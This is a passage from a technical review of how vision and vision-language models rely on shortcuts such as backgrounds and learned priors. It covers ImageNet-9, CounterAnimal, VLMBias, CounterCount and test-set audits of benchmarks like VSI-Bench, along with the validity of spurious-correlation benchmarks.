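| ImageNet-9, Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 | 14.6% |

The networks in the top two rows perform about as well as each other on the original photographs and on random backgrounds, so the gap is larger with IN-9L training because that network gains more from a matching background.

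Across the architectures Xiao and colleagues tried, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 after training on IN-9L. They couldn't explain the difference. Training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and in a separate experiment more training data barely changed it.

More accurate networks also tended to have smaller gaps. The least accurate ImageNet-trained network in the comparison had a gap of 13.6 points, and the most accurate had a gap of 7.8. Although backgrounds misled the most accurate network less, it was better at naming the class from the background alone, with 20.6% accuracy against 15.7%.

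### Backgrounds alone, and backgrounds chosen to mislead

Networks trained only on backgrounds reached about 40% to 50% accuracy on the original photographs, where random guessing gives 11%. A little of that accuracy may come from the object, because the blanked rectangle reveals its size and proportions. A network trained on objects against black, which had no natural backgrounds to learn from, still scored about 23% on the background-only tests. The silhouettes in No-FG reveal much more about the object, and a network trained on them scored 70.9% on test images of the same kind.

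Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network trained on IN-9L predict the background's class. That figure is a worst case over many backgrounds; accuracy on random backgrounds was 75.6%. The errors were also concentrated in a few backgrounds. The most effective insect background caused this error for about 52% of the objects that weren't insects, while most insect backgrounds caused it far less often.

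The paper also highlights its finding that a network trained on the original ImageNet-9 images needs the background to classify about 35% of the test set correctly. This figure counts photographs that the network classifies correctly when whole but gets wrong in their Mixed-Rand version. It does not control for errors caused by cutting and pasting. The same network's accuracy fell 12 points between Original and Mixed-Same, so a new background of the right class was enough to cause an error on at least 12% of the test images. A fair estimate of how often the network needs a background of the right class would be well below 35%.

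### What it costs to train on random backgrounds

Training on Mixed-Rand images removed the gap almost entirely, as the bottom row of the table shows, and raised accuracy on random backgrounds by 18 points. It also lowered accuracy on the original photographs from 86.0% to 73.2%. The row above suggests that most of this drop comes from cutting and pasting the training images, rather than from losing a useful cue. Training on Mixed-Same images, which are also cut and pasted but keep informative backgrounds, lowered accuracy to 75.0%. That accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.7 points, and making the backgrounds random lowered accuracy by less than two more.

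If the pasting causes most of the loss in accuracy, adding ordinary photographs to the training data should help. *ForAug* (2025) recombines objects and backgrounds to make extra training images, and reports that mixing in the original ImageNet images was crucial to its results.

A network trained on Mixed-Next, where each class always has the same wrong background, learned to associate backgrounds with the wrong classes, much like model C in the opening section. It scored 78.1% on Mixed-Next but 48.5% on Mixed-Same. On backgrounds alone it scored 8.2%, which is below chance.

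### Is the background legitimate evidence?

Many debiasing methods assume that classifiers should not use the background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), for instance, starts from the premise that only the foreground determines the label. People do assign labels this way, since a dog underwater is still a dog, but it doesn't follow that someone trying to recognise the dog should ignore the water.

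Treat the object and the background as independent pieces of evidence, and suppose that dogs and fish are equally common:

odds of dog over fish = odds from the object × odds from the background

A clear view of a dog might favour "dog" over "fish" by 1,000 to 1. If an underwater background favours "fish" by 50 to 1, the combined odds are still 20 to 1 for "dog". But if the dog is blurred and favours "dog" by only 5 to 1, the same background makes "fish" ten times as likely as "dog". A classifier that weighed the evidence perfectly for ordinary photographs would therefore still make some extra mistakes on Mixed-Rand, so part of the background gap does not reflect a fault in the classifier.

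Xiao and colleagues accept that people also use context, particularly when an object is blurred or distorted. They argue that most ImageNet objects are recognisable on their own, so the networks appear to rely on backgrounds more than people do. This is plausible, but they report no human scores on the mixed images, so the networks' gap of 6 to 22 points can't be compared with a human one.

Whether relying on backgrounds is a problem depends on the task. Someone identifying a distant bird at dusk is right to consider the lake it is sitting on. But a system built to detect animals outside their usual range would fail at that task if it relied on the background in the same way.

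### CounterAnimal: animals photographed in unusual places

Pasting is still a drawback, even with Mixed-Same as a control, because the resulting images are not real photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* by collecting real photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people record wildlife. They studied CLIP, which can classify images "zero-shot", without further training, by picking the class name that best matches each image. CLIP had done well on robustness tests derived from ImageNet, but researchers had mostly designed those tests around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models.

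Wang and colleagues built their test set, CounterAnimal, in four steps:

1. They downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs for each of a range of animals that are also ImageNet classes.
2. They removed photographs that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, or where something hid most of the animal.
3. They labelled each background by hand as snow, grass, water, sky and so on.
4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs, giving it all 1,000 ImageNet class names to choose from. If its accuracy on an animal differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds, they kept the animal. The background with the highest accuracy became the "easy" group and the one with the lowest became the "hard" group.

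The final CounterAnimal dataset covers 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The CLIP model used for selection identified 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

The easy backgrounds are usually the more common ones, as expected if models learn them as shortcuts. Wang and colleagues searched for each animal in LAION-5B, one of the LAION collections used to train CLIP models, and counted the backgrounds in the 100 closest matches. The easy background was more common than the hard one for 36 of the 44 animals they list, though many counts are small. For the arctic fox, the hard background (grass) was slightly more common than the easy one (snow).

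All the CLIP and ImageNet-trained models they tested lost accuracy on the hard photographs, though the ImageNet models often lost less. The CLIP models trained on OpenAI's data lost 13 to 24 points. Larger networks and more carefully filtered data reliably reduced the drop, but training on more data didn't. Wang and colleagues also tested LLaVA, which attaches a CLIP image encoder to a language model, with only 20 class names per animal. Its accuracy fell by a quarter, from 40% on the easy photographs to 30% on the hard ones. Under the same conditions, the accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 version of CLIP fell by about a sixth, from 86% to 72%.

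### Does choosing photographs by one model's errors favour other models?

The project page for the CounterAnimal paper, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, says that models trained on ImageNet are more robust than CLIP. But the photographs were chosen because a CLIP model did badly on some of them. This is the adversarial filtering that Bowman and Dahl criticised, in which a different model can do better simply by making different mistakes.

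Wang and colleagues ran the obvious check themselves. They repeated the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP and called the result CounterAnimal-I. The table gives the drop in accuracy from easy to hard photographs, in percentage points:

| Model | Training data | CounterAnimal (chosen by CLIP) | CounterAnimal-I (chosen by ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, which chose CounterAnimal | LAION-400M | 30.2 | 19.7 |
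| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 15.1 | 14.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B (filtered) | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-50, which chose CounterAnimal-I | ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 7.7 | 12.7 |

The ImageNet models do much worse on CounterAnimal-I, which was selected using an ImageNet model, than on CounterAnimal, and their ranking against the CLIP models reverses. The ranking also reverses among models with nearly equal accuracy on the easy photographs. On the hard photographs of CounterAnimal, ResNet-101 and the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 are 1.9 and 4.4 points ahead of the CLIP model closest to them in easy-photograph accuracy, but on those of CounterAnimal-I they are 8.1 and 1.5 points behind.

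Wang and colleagues read this as support for their method, arguing that models trained on different data learn different shortcuts, so images for testing CLIP have to be selected with CLIP. That argument supports using CounterAnimal to find CLIP's weaknesses, but not the claim that ImageNet models are more robust. Testing that claim would require photographs chosen without using either kind of model. Other evidence is also mixed. *From What to How* (2025) finds CLIP more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers, though its test includes 50 artefacts already known from particular datasets.

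Selecting on errors also inflates the drop for the model used for the selection. Averaging over 80 prompts instead of the single "A photo of" prompt used in the selection cut that CLIP model's drop from 30.2 to 23.5 points. Some animals may also have qualified by chance. If an animal had about 150 photographs in one group and 130 in the other, roughly the average here, and the model's true accuracy were 70% on both, the measured accuracies would differ by more than five points about 36% of the time. Chance differences of that size can't explain average drops of 15 points in models that weren't used for the selection, but they do make the results for single animals unreliable.

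A better test of CLIP's training method keeps the data fixed. Wang and colleagues made ColoredCOCO, a nine-class set of objects on coloured backgrounds, in which each class had its own colour in 80% of the training images. They fine-tuned CLIP models on it, using either CLIP's usual objective of matching images to captions or ordinary supervised training, and then tested them with the colours changed. With captions that named only the object, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 version fell from 95.7% to 0.8% under CLIP's objective and from 94.4% to 5.3% under supervised training. A ViT-B/16 version fell to 21.0% and 1.3% respectively. Neither objective prevented the drop, and three of the four scores after the colour change were below the 11% that guessing would give.

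### How much of the CounterAnimal drop is due to the background?

In natural photographs, unlike pasted images, the animal can change along with the background. A polar bear on grass may differ from one on snow in its pose, its distance from the camera and how much of it is visible. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested for this by cutting out the animal with a segmentation model, placing it on plain grey and enlarging it. The drop in accuracy should have vanished if the background were its only cause, but for a CLIP ViT-L/14 it shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5.

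On this evidence, up to 6.5 of the 15 points come from the background and the rest from harder photographs. This split is rough because enlarging the animal may itself help more with the hard photographs, which would make the background's share smaller, and because imperfect cut-outs could leave some background in place. The 8.5 figure also relies on using the correct answer to choose among possible cut-outs, but a method that didn't use the answer gave a similar figure, 8.8.

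Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, found an even smaller role for the background. They blocked groups of image patches inside a CLIP ViT-B/16 to see which ones supported its answer, and called an error background-driven if those patches lay mostly outside the animal. The model got 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones wrong. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the mistakes on the easy photographs and 7.26% on the hard ones, or 2.0% and 3.4% of all photographs in each group. They therefore account for only about 1.4 of the 14.5 extra percentage points of error on the hard photographs. In most of its mistakes, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

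This method probably undercounts the errors caused by backgrounds. Suppose a snowy background normally makes the model more likely to answer "polar bear". On grass, the model lacks that cue and may choose another kind of bear based only on patches of the animal. The change of background would have caused the error, but Agarwal and colleagues would count it as a confusion between similar animals. The true share of errors caused by backgrounds probably lies between their estimate and the one from the grey backgrounds.

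A model's internal activity can also mislead about its reliance on backgrounds, because vision transformers, the design behind most CLIP models, pass information between all parts of an image. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) found that background regions in two such models indicated the correct class about 90% of the time. They did so much less often once the object was covered, because the signal in the background had come from the object.

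### Newer tests and results

Researchers still use ImageNet-9, although the strongest models have little room left to improve on it. CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 91.9% on Mixed-Rand in tests by Rubinstein and colleagues. The same model scores only 17.6% on the background part of ImageNet-D, a set of images generated by a diffusion model. Its score there rises to 60.4% when it receives automatically cut-out objects instead of whole images.

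More pre-training doesn't guarantee a smaller background gap. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that DINOv2, a vision transformer with advanced pre-training, has a larger gap than networks trained only on ImageNet with modern methods. Some debiased ResNets had slightly smaller gaps but much lower accuracy on the separate versions of ImageNet-9, so judging them by the gap alone would have made them look better than they were. The paper's own model, which finds the object and then hides everything else, had the smallest gap, at 2.4 points.

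Two papers compare individual images instead of averages. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs each Mixed-Same image with the Mixed-Rand image that has the same object in the same place, and repeats the comparison with the background removed in case the result depends on which new background the object was given. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) tracks the probability that a model gives to the correct class, which can reveal a shift too small to change the model's answer. The paper covers 24 ready-made classifiers and 48 trained on four versions of ImageNet-9. *SwordBench* (2026) uses CounterAnimal in a new way, training on the photographs with common backgrounds and testing on those with uncommon ones, so that the link between animal and background in the training data is at least known.

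Image generators have made much larger tests possible, but *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) warns that generated backgrounds can contain unwanted objects. *ImageNet-BG* (2025) sorts its 434,121 test images into five quality levels, so users can check whether a result depends on the badly made ones.

Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background, then varied the size, viewpoint and orientation. Their set, COVAR, has 396,000 images. New backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. COVAR has no control equivalent to Mixed-Same, so an unknown share of that loss may come from the editing.

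Shrinking the object had the largest effect. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. Background-driven errors therefore rose from about 7% of all images to 25%. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much but left the share of errors driven by the background nearly the same. A smaller object provides less information, so even a classifier that weighted the evidence appropriately would rely more on the background, which in COVAR would often lead to a wrong answer.

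## Testing vision-language models whose training data is unknown

Wang and colleagues could search the public LAION collection to see which backgrounds were common in CLIP's training data. Vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text. Most of their developers don't publish the training data, so outsiders can't repeat that check or count how often each answer occurred in training, as Goyal and colleagues did for "tennis". The model may also have trained on the test questions and their answers, as with HANS. Re-splitting a public dataset, as VQA-CP does, no longer creates a shift for a model that has already trained on both the training and test questions.

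Researchers have worked around unknown training data in two ways. Some rely on facts about the world instead of training statistics. Dogs in any model's training data nearly always had four legs, so a picture of a five-legged dog conflicts with the prior the model learned. Others examine the test set instead of the model, searching for patterns that would let a model answer without using the image.

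### Animals with an extra leg

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things and asked models to count. Their benchmark, VLMBias, has 464 pictures, each at three sizes. They made the animals and logos with image generators, drew the rest with code, and had people reject unclear results. The table gives the average accuracy of five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

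| Subject | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 2.12% |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Car and shoe logos | A signature element changed, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.13% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% |
| Chess and xiangqi starting positions | One piece removed or replaced | 26.25% |
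| Optical illusions | Half original, half altered to reverse the answer | 50.87% |

Mean accuracy over the seven subjects is 17.05%. This includes the unaltered illusions, and counting only the altered ones would lower it to about 13%. Vo and colleagues also report an average bias rate of 75.70%, which is the share of answers that match the usual fact or, for the grids, the surrounding pattern.

Earlier tests often put a false statement in the question, and that statement might itself have misled the model. VLMBias uses neutral wording, such as "How many legs does this animal have?". As a control, Vo and colleagues also asked about 66 unaltered pictures, and every model answered every question correctly. This shows that the models have learned the usual answers, but not that they can count, because a model could also score 100% by identifying what is in each picture and recalling the usual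 answer, such as "four" for a puma's legs.

A separate yes/no question, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", has a similar weakness. The models scored 100% on the original pictures and 25.11% on the altered ones. Part of that difference could come from a general preference for "yes", because the right answer is "yes" for every original and "no" for every altered picture.

The illusions show how an altered item can expose recall. The model o4-mini scored 90.40% on the originals, which by itself would look like good perception, but 12.12% on the altered versions. The gap doesn't prove that it had trained on the test pictures, since many textbooks give the answers to famous illusions.

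### Results for newer models

GPT-5 scored 30.72% on VLMBias, and Grok-4 scored 17.71%. Later models' scores vary widely, according to the results table on ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* page. In the table below, VLMsAreBlind tests perception of simple shapes, and CountBench tests ordinary counting.

| Model | VLMBias | VLMsAreBlind | CountBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed2.0 Pro | 77.4 | 98.6 | 95.5 |
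| Seed2.0 Lite | 74.8 | 97.0 | 97.1 |
| Seed1.8 | 62.0 | 93.0 | 96.3 |
| Seed2.0 Mini | 58.4 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.6 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0 | 84.2 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.4 | 77.2 | 90.3 |

These models score about the same on ordinary counting, but their VLMBias scores span 56 points. The score of 77.4 is far above the first results, though its cause is less clear. The VLMBias data is public, and ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* lists the benchmark among the company's main perception results, so developers now have a reason to work directly on improving their VLMBias scores.

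Every altered animal in VLMBias has exactly one extra leg, so a model could get all of them right without better perception by learning to answer "the usual number plus one". There is no evidence that ByteDance trained on such pictures, and its models also do well on VLMsAreBlind, where that rule would not help.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) made this trick harder by varying the edits. Its 554 pairs of pictures include animals with parts missing and animals with several extra, such as a cat with three tails. Each question has four possible answers. The 16 models tested averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People, by majority vote of 25 per picture, scored 98.9% and 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scored highest on the normal pictures, with 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. The open model Gemma-4-31B scored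 64.6% on the altered pictures. All these models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Turning it on for four open models added 3.8 points on average.

How much accuracy drops on altered pictures depends on the subject. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) introduces PriVE-Bench, a test with pictures from five domains. It reports that GPT-5's accuracy on counting fell from 93.2% on the original pictures to 15.1% on the altered ones, where 84.5% of its answers followed the prior. On industrial pictures, however, GPT-5 scored higher on the altered versions (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%). The medical results are hard to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4 got only 47.6% of the original pictures right.

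### Does the prior or weak perception cause the failures?

A wrong answer that matches the usual fact can come from the prior or from a miscount. A model that overlooks one leg of a five-legged dog will answer "four" even if the prior has no effect. In VLMBias the wrong answer suggested by the prior is often just one away from the right one, so the high bias rate could come from either cause or both.

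CounterCount gives better evidence. On altered pictures, 77% of the errors were the usual count, compared with the 33% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, so the prior clearly biases the answers. But accuracy on these pictures also fell from 69% when the right count was two to 20% when it was seven or more, as it would if the models counted poorly. Accuracy on normal pictures showed no such decline, because there the prior gives the right answer even when a model counts poorly.

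Results from removing the background from the VLMBias pictures, or changing it beyond recognition, also point to both causes. The average bias rate fell by 41 points but accuracy rose by only 21, so about half of the answers that stopped following the prior were still wrong. The clearest case is o4-mini on the animal pictures, in a test where Vo and colleagues showed it a normal and a five-legged animal as examples, then warned it that the next one had an unusual number of legs. Its bias rate dropped from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy only reached 8.30%, so most of its answers were neither the usual number nor the correct one. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81% with the same examples and warning, but that is not necessarily better counting, because answering "five" every time would have scored 75%.

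Vo and colleagues argue that the image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, detects the extra leg and the language model then overrides it. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output in a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, to tell five-legged mammals from four-legged ones. The classifier was right 95.26% of the time, while the full model scored 49.71% and almost always answered "four". But the classifier may have used a shortcut, because the procedure for making five-legged animals includes an extra editing step, which could leave traces that are easier to detect than a leg. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes a control for this problem, which is to run the normal pictures through the same image generator. The full LLaVA model also scored only 65.52% at telling five plain rectangles from four, a task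 with no familiar answer to override.

Alzahrani and colleagues also conclude that models have the visual evidence but underuse it. They increased 14 open models' attention to the relevant parts of the pictures, which raised accuracy on altered pictures by 3.3 points, a small part of a 42-point gap. They also chose the best of 12 settings for each model using the same data on which they measured the gain.

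Other results more directly support the prior as the explanation. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) reports that five models were less accurate on questions with a very strong prior, even when they had answered every check on the visual evidence correctly. Rewording a question to weaken the prior could change the final answer while the answers to the checks stayed the same. Results from models trained to point at objects also show that the legs in VLMBias are visible enough to count. Moondream, with only two billion parameters, got 74.36% of the animals right by marking each leg and counting the marks.

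The two causes also interact. As with blurred objects and their backgrounds, weaker evidence from the image makes the prior count for more. Suppose one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and what the model detects favours five over four by 100 to 1:

odds of five legs over four = 1/10,000 × 100 = 1/100

"Four" is then the best answer. If the model learns that one picture in ten is altered in this way, the odds become about 11 to 1 for five. Alzahrani and colleagues gave models a similar warning, telling them that some images were digitally altered and that they should count only what they saw. Accuracy rose by only 4.3 points. Either the models extract much weaker evidence than in this example, or they make poor use of the warning. The prior seems to determine which wrong answer most models give, but weak perception explains much of why they are wrong.

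### Training a probe on the test set

An audit of the test set doesn't require any knowledge of a model's training data. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, recommend it as a step before a benchmark's release. Despite the title, the aim is to find questions that a model could answer without the image, not to train a better model. The procedure is:

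1. Discard the images or videos and keep the questions, answer options and correct answers.
2. Divide the questions at random into five parts, called folds.
3. Fine-tune a language model on four folds and have it answer the fifth. Repeat until every fold has had its turn.
4. Give each question a score: the probability that the model assigned to the correct option or, for numerical questions, how close its answer came.
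5. Remove or rewrite the questions with the highest scores, or vary their answers, and run the audit again.

The language model, here Qwen2-7B, acts as a probe. It never trains on a question before answering it, so it can succeed only by using knowledge from its earlier training or patterns that the questions share. Brown and colleagues separate the two by subtracting the probe's score before any fine-tuning from its score afterwards.

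The patterns can be very simple. In VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and layout in videos of rooms, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, which tests similar skills on still images, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that included them. Some object sizes are also easy to guess. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm.

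| Benchmark | Probe before fine-tuning | Probe after | Gain in points | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, numerical | 24.0 | 46.0 | 21.9 | – |
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

(The GPT-4o column gives ordinary accuracy. The probe's scores are average probabilities or partial credit for numbers, so the two can't be compared directly.)

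VSI-Bench and CV-Bench generate their questions from templates, which may be why the probe learned so much from them. The CV-Bench figure varied from about 13 to 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the audit. Random folds can also put questions about the same room in both the training and test sets, but keeping each room's questions in one fold lowered the overall gain on VSI-Bench only from 17.9 to 17.0 points.

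### How the audit differs from a blind test

The usual check is a blind test, which withholds the image and measures how many questions a model still gets right. An early example was the question-only network for the original VQA data, though it was trained on VQA questions. Researchers normally test current models without further training, so a blind test measures only how well a model can answer from what it has already learned.

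Before fine-tuning, the probe scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on both MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, so both would pass a blind test. Fine-tuning added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar, whose designers had already filtered out questions that language models could answer blind. The larger gain matters because a model can learn VSI-Bench's patterns without having trained on its test questions. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made from the same templates about other rooms, the model's VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it.

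MMMU, a collection of questions from many academic subjects, gives the opposite result. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the images, but the probe learned almost nothing from the other folds. Brown and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's score to knowledge from pre-training. GPT-4o could also have memorised some answers from MMMU itself, and we can't distinguish between these explanations using the blind test or the audit. As with HANS, new questions of the same kind and difficulty would help.

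### Filtering VSI-Bench

To see what repairs achieve, Brown and colleagues removed 2,768 of VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions. They chose these with handwritten rules for each question type, such as dropping questions where an object's size is close to the average for its kind. LLaVA-Video-7B then scored as follows:

| LLaVA-Video-7B | Full set: video / blind | Gap | Filtered set: video / blind | Gap |
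|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 / 25.9 | 10.8 | 31.3 / 20.3 | 11.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 / 44.7 | 12.4 | 48.7 / 32.0 | 16.7 |

For the fine-tuned model, filtering cut the blind score by 12.7 points and the score with video by 8.4. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap between the two scores at 12.4 points on average, so the choice of questions mattered. The filtered set still contains shortcuts, since fine-tuning raised the blind score on it by 11.7 points, two-thirds of the gain with video.

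This is stronger evidence for handwritten filters than for the automated audit. When Brown and colleagues removed the same share of questions automatically within each type, using scores from a simpler probe, the gap reached only 14.1 to 14.7. Changing the probe from Qwen2-7B to LLaMA-3-8B replaced about 40% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions. Filtering also changed what the benchmark covers, removing 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones.

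### What each approach leaves undetected

Following the prior lowers a model's score on altered pictures, whereas on a successfully filtered test set it neither helps nor hurts. Filtering can go too far, however. If a designer deletes most of the questions whose answer is "2", the prior is reversed and the filtered set becomes a shifted test set like VQA-CP. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can create new answer priors, but they didn't repeat the audit on the filtered VSI-Bench.

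The audit measures the test set, so it can't show whether a particular model used the patterns it finds. It also misses every shortcut that involves the image, such as the link between rackets and "tennis" in VQA v2. A small gain doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean, since a stronger probe might learn more.

Altered pictures test the model only for priors that the designer thought of and could put in a picture. The range is narrow, partly because the pictures are hard to make. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports that only 110 of 302 generated counting pictures passed inspection. A low score on such pictures also doesn't show how often the model is wrong on ordinary ones, where the usual answer is nearly always right.

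VLMBias would do badly in the audit. Its leg-counting questions don't name the animal, and the answer is "five" for 68 of the 91 animals and "three" for the rest. A text-only probe could learn to answer "five" every time and score 75%, far above the 2.12% that the five models averaged with the pictures. The low scores are still informative, because those models had evidently not learned this pattern. A high score from a model trained after the benchmark's release is harder to trust. CounterCount's varied edits offer more protection, but a probe that learned to rule out the usual count would still have only three options left.

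## Whether these tests agree with each other and with direct measures of shortcut use

The CSS method gained 19 points on VQA-CP but only half a point on VQA-CE, although both benchmarks test for shortcuts in visual question answering. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreements among other benchmarks. They started from SubpopBench, a collection of 12 datasets. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on these datasets, trying 16 random combinations of settings for each method. The usual score on all the datasets is worst-group accuracy, so a method that resists shortcuts in general should do well on most of them.

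The rankings of methods on Waterbirds and CelebA (hair colour in celebrity photographs, with gender as the cue) were only mildly similar. Methods that scored higher on Waterbirds tended to score lower on NICO++, which has photographs of 60 kinds of object in six settings such as grass or water. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

### Why Waterbirds and NICO++ disagree

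One reason is that the two datasets pose different problems. Yang and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations from rare attributes (such as an unusual background), rare labels, and attributes missing from the training data. Some combinations of object and setting in NICO++ have no training images, so rebalancing the data can't help with them. Retraining the classifier on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets dominated by spurious correlations and by 11.9 on those with rare labels. It made no difference for rare attributes and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for missing ones.

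*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a similar theoretical explanation. Methods that use group information have an advantage when simple cues shift strongly, as in Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds, but not when the shifts are subtler. The amount of data also matters, since on the paper's version of Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation beat standard training by three points with 500 training examples but by only one point with 2,000.

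Noise probably adds to the disagreement. NICO++ has 360 possible groups and 17,483 test images, or fewer than 50 images per group on average. At 35% accuracy, a group of 50 has a sampling error of nearly seven points, while the methods' scores have a standard deviation of 5.8. Methods tested on the same images share some of that error, so sampling error doesn't account for the whole spread. Bell and colleagues cite the large spread as evidence that neither benchmark is saturated, but small groups can also produce a large spread.

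The result also depends on whether the methods had group labels. Bell and colleagues apparently used scores from runs in which they did. Yang and colleagues also published scores for 17 methods without group labels in either training or validation. Last-layer retraining came first on both datasets in those runs, with 89.0% on Waterbirds and 38.0% on NICO++. Across the 17 methods, the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ scores is about 0.39, or −0.12 if last-layer retraining is left out, so the two tests look more unrelated than opposed.

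Even on a single dataset, the choice of score can change how models rank. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy often had lower worst-case precision. Precision for a label is the share of a model's predictions of that label that are correct, and worst-case precision is the lowest such share across labels. For example, a chest X-ray model can find more of the sick patients in its worst group by labelling more people as sick, but then a larger share of the people it labels as sick are not.

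### Three requirements and the statistic K

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark of spurious correlations:

1. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of accuracy across groups.
2. Different methods should get different scores. They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
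3. The benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

The third, called convergent validity, is a way to check construct validity when there is no true measure to compare with. It is only indirect evidence, since two benchmarks can agree because both reward the same trick, as two splits built like VQA-CP would.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, Bell and colleagues needed a number for how much harder the spurious correlation makes a task. The usual choice, mutual information, measures only how often cue and label go together. If noise replaced every background in Waterbirds, the background labels would still predict the bird, but no model could use them. So their statistic, K, compares two trained models:

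K = log [ P(correct labels of the worst test group | its images, reweighted model) ÷ P(correct labels of the worst test group | its images, standard model) ]

Both models have the same architecture. When the reweighted one is trained, each example's weight is the size of the training set divided by the size of the example's group. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets a weight of about 86, against 1.4 for a landbird on land, so reweighting penalises a model for relying on the background.

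If the standard model gives the correct label of an image in the worst group a probability of 20%, and the reweighted model gives it 75%, then K = log(0.75 ÷ 0.20) = 1.32, the value reported for Waterbirds. The reported values are small enough to suggest that K is averaged over images. A value near zero means that penalising the cue makes little difference, and a negative value means that it makes predictions worse.

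K behaved as intended in most of the checks. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA or added noise to the birds, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. Replacing reweighting with group DRO gave almost the same values, with a correlation of 0.97, and changing the learning rate or batch size made little difference.

### Which benchmarks pass

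In the table below, convergent validity is the rate at which the correlation between two benchmarks' scores falls as their K values move apart. A value of 0.41 means the correlation drops by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity | Requirements failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | None |
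| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | None |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | None |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | None |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | None |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | None |
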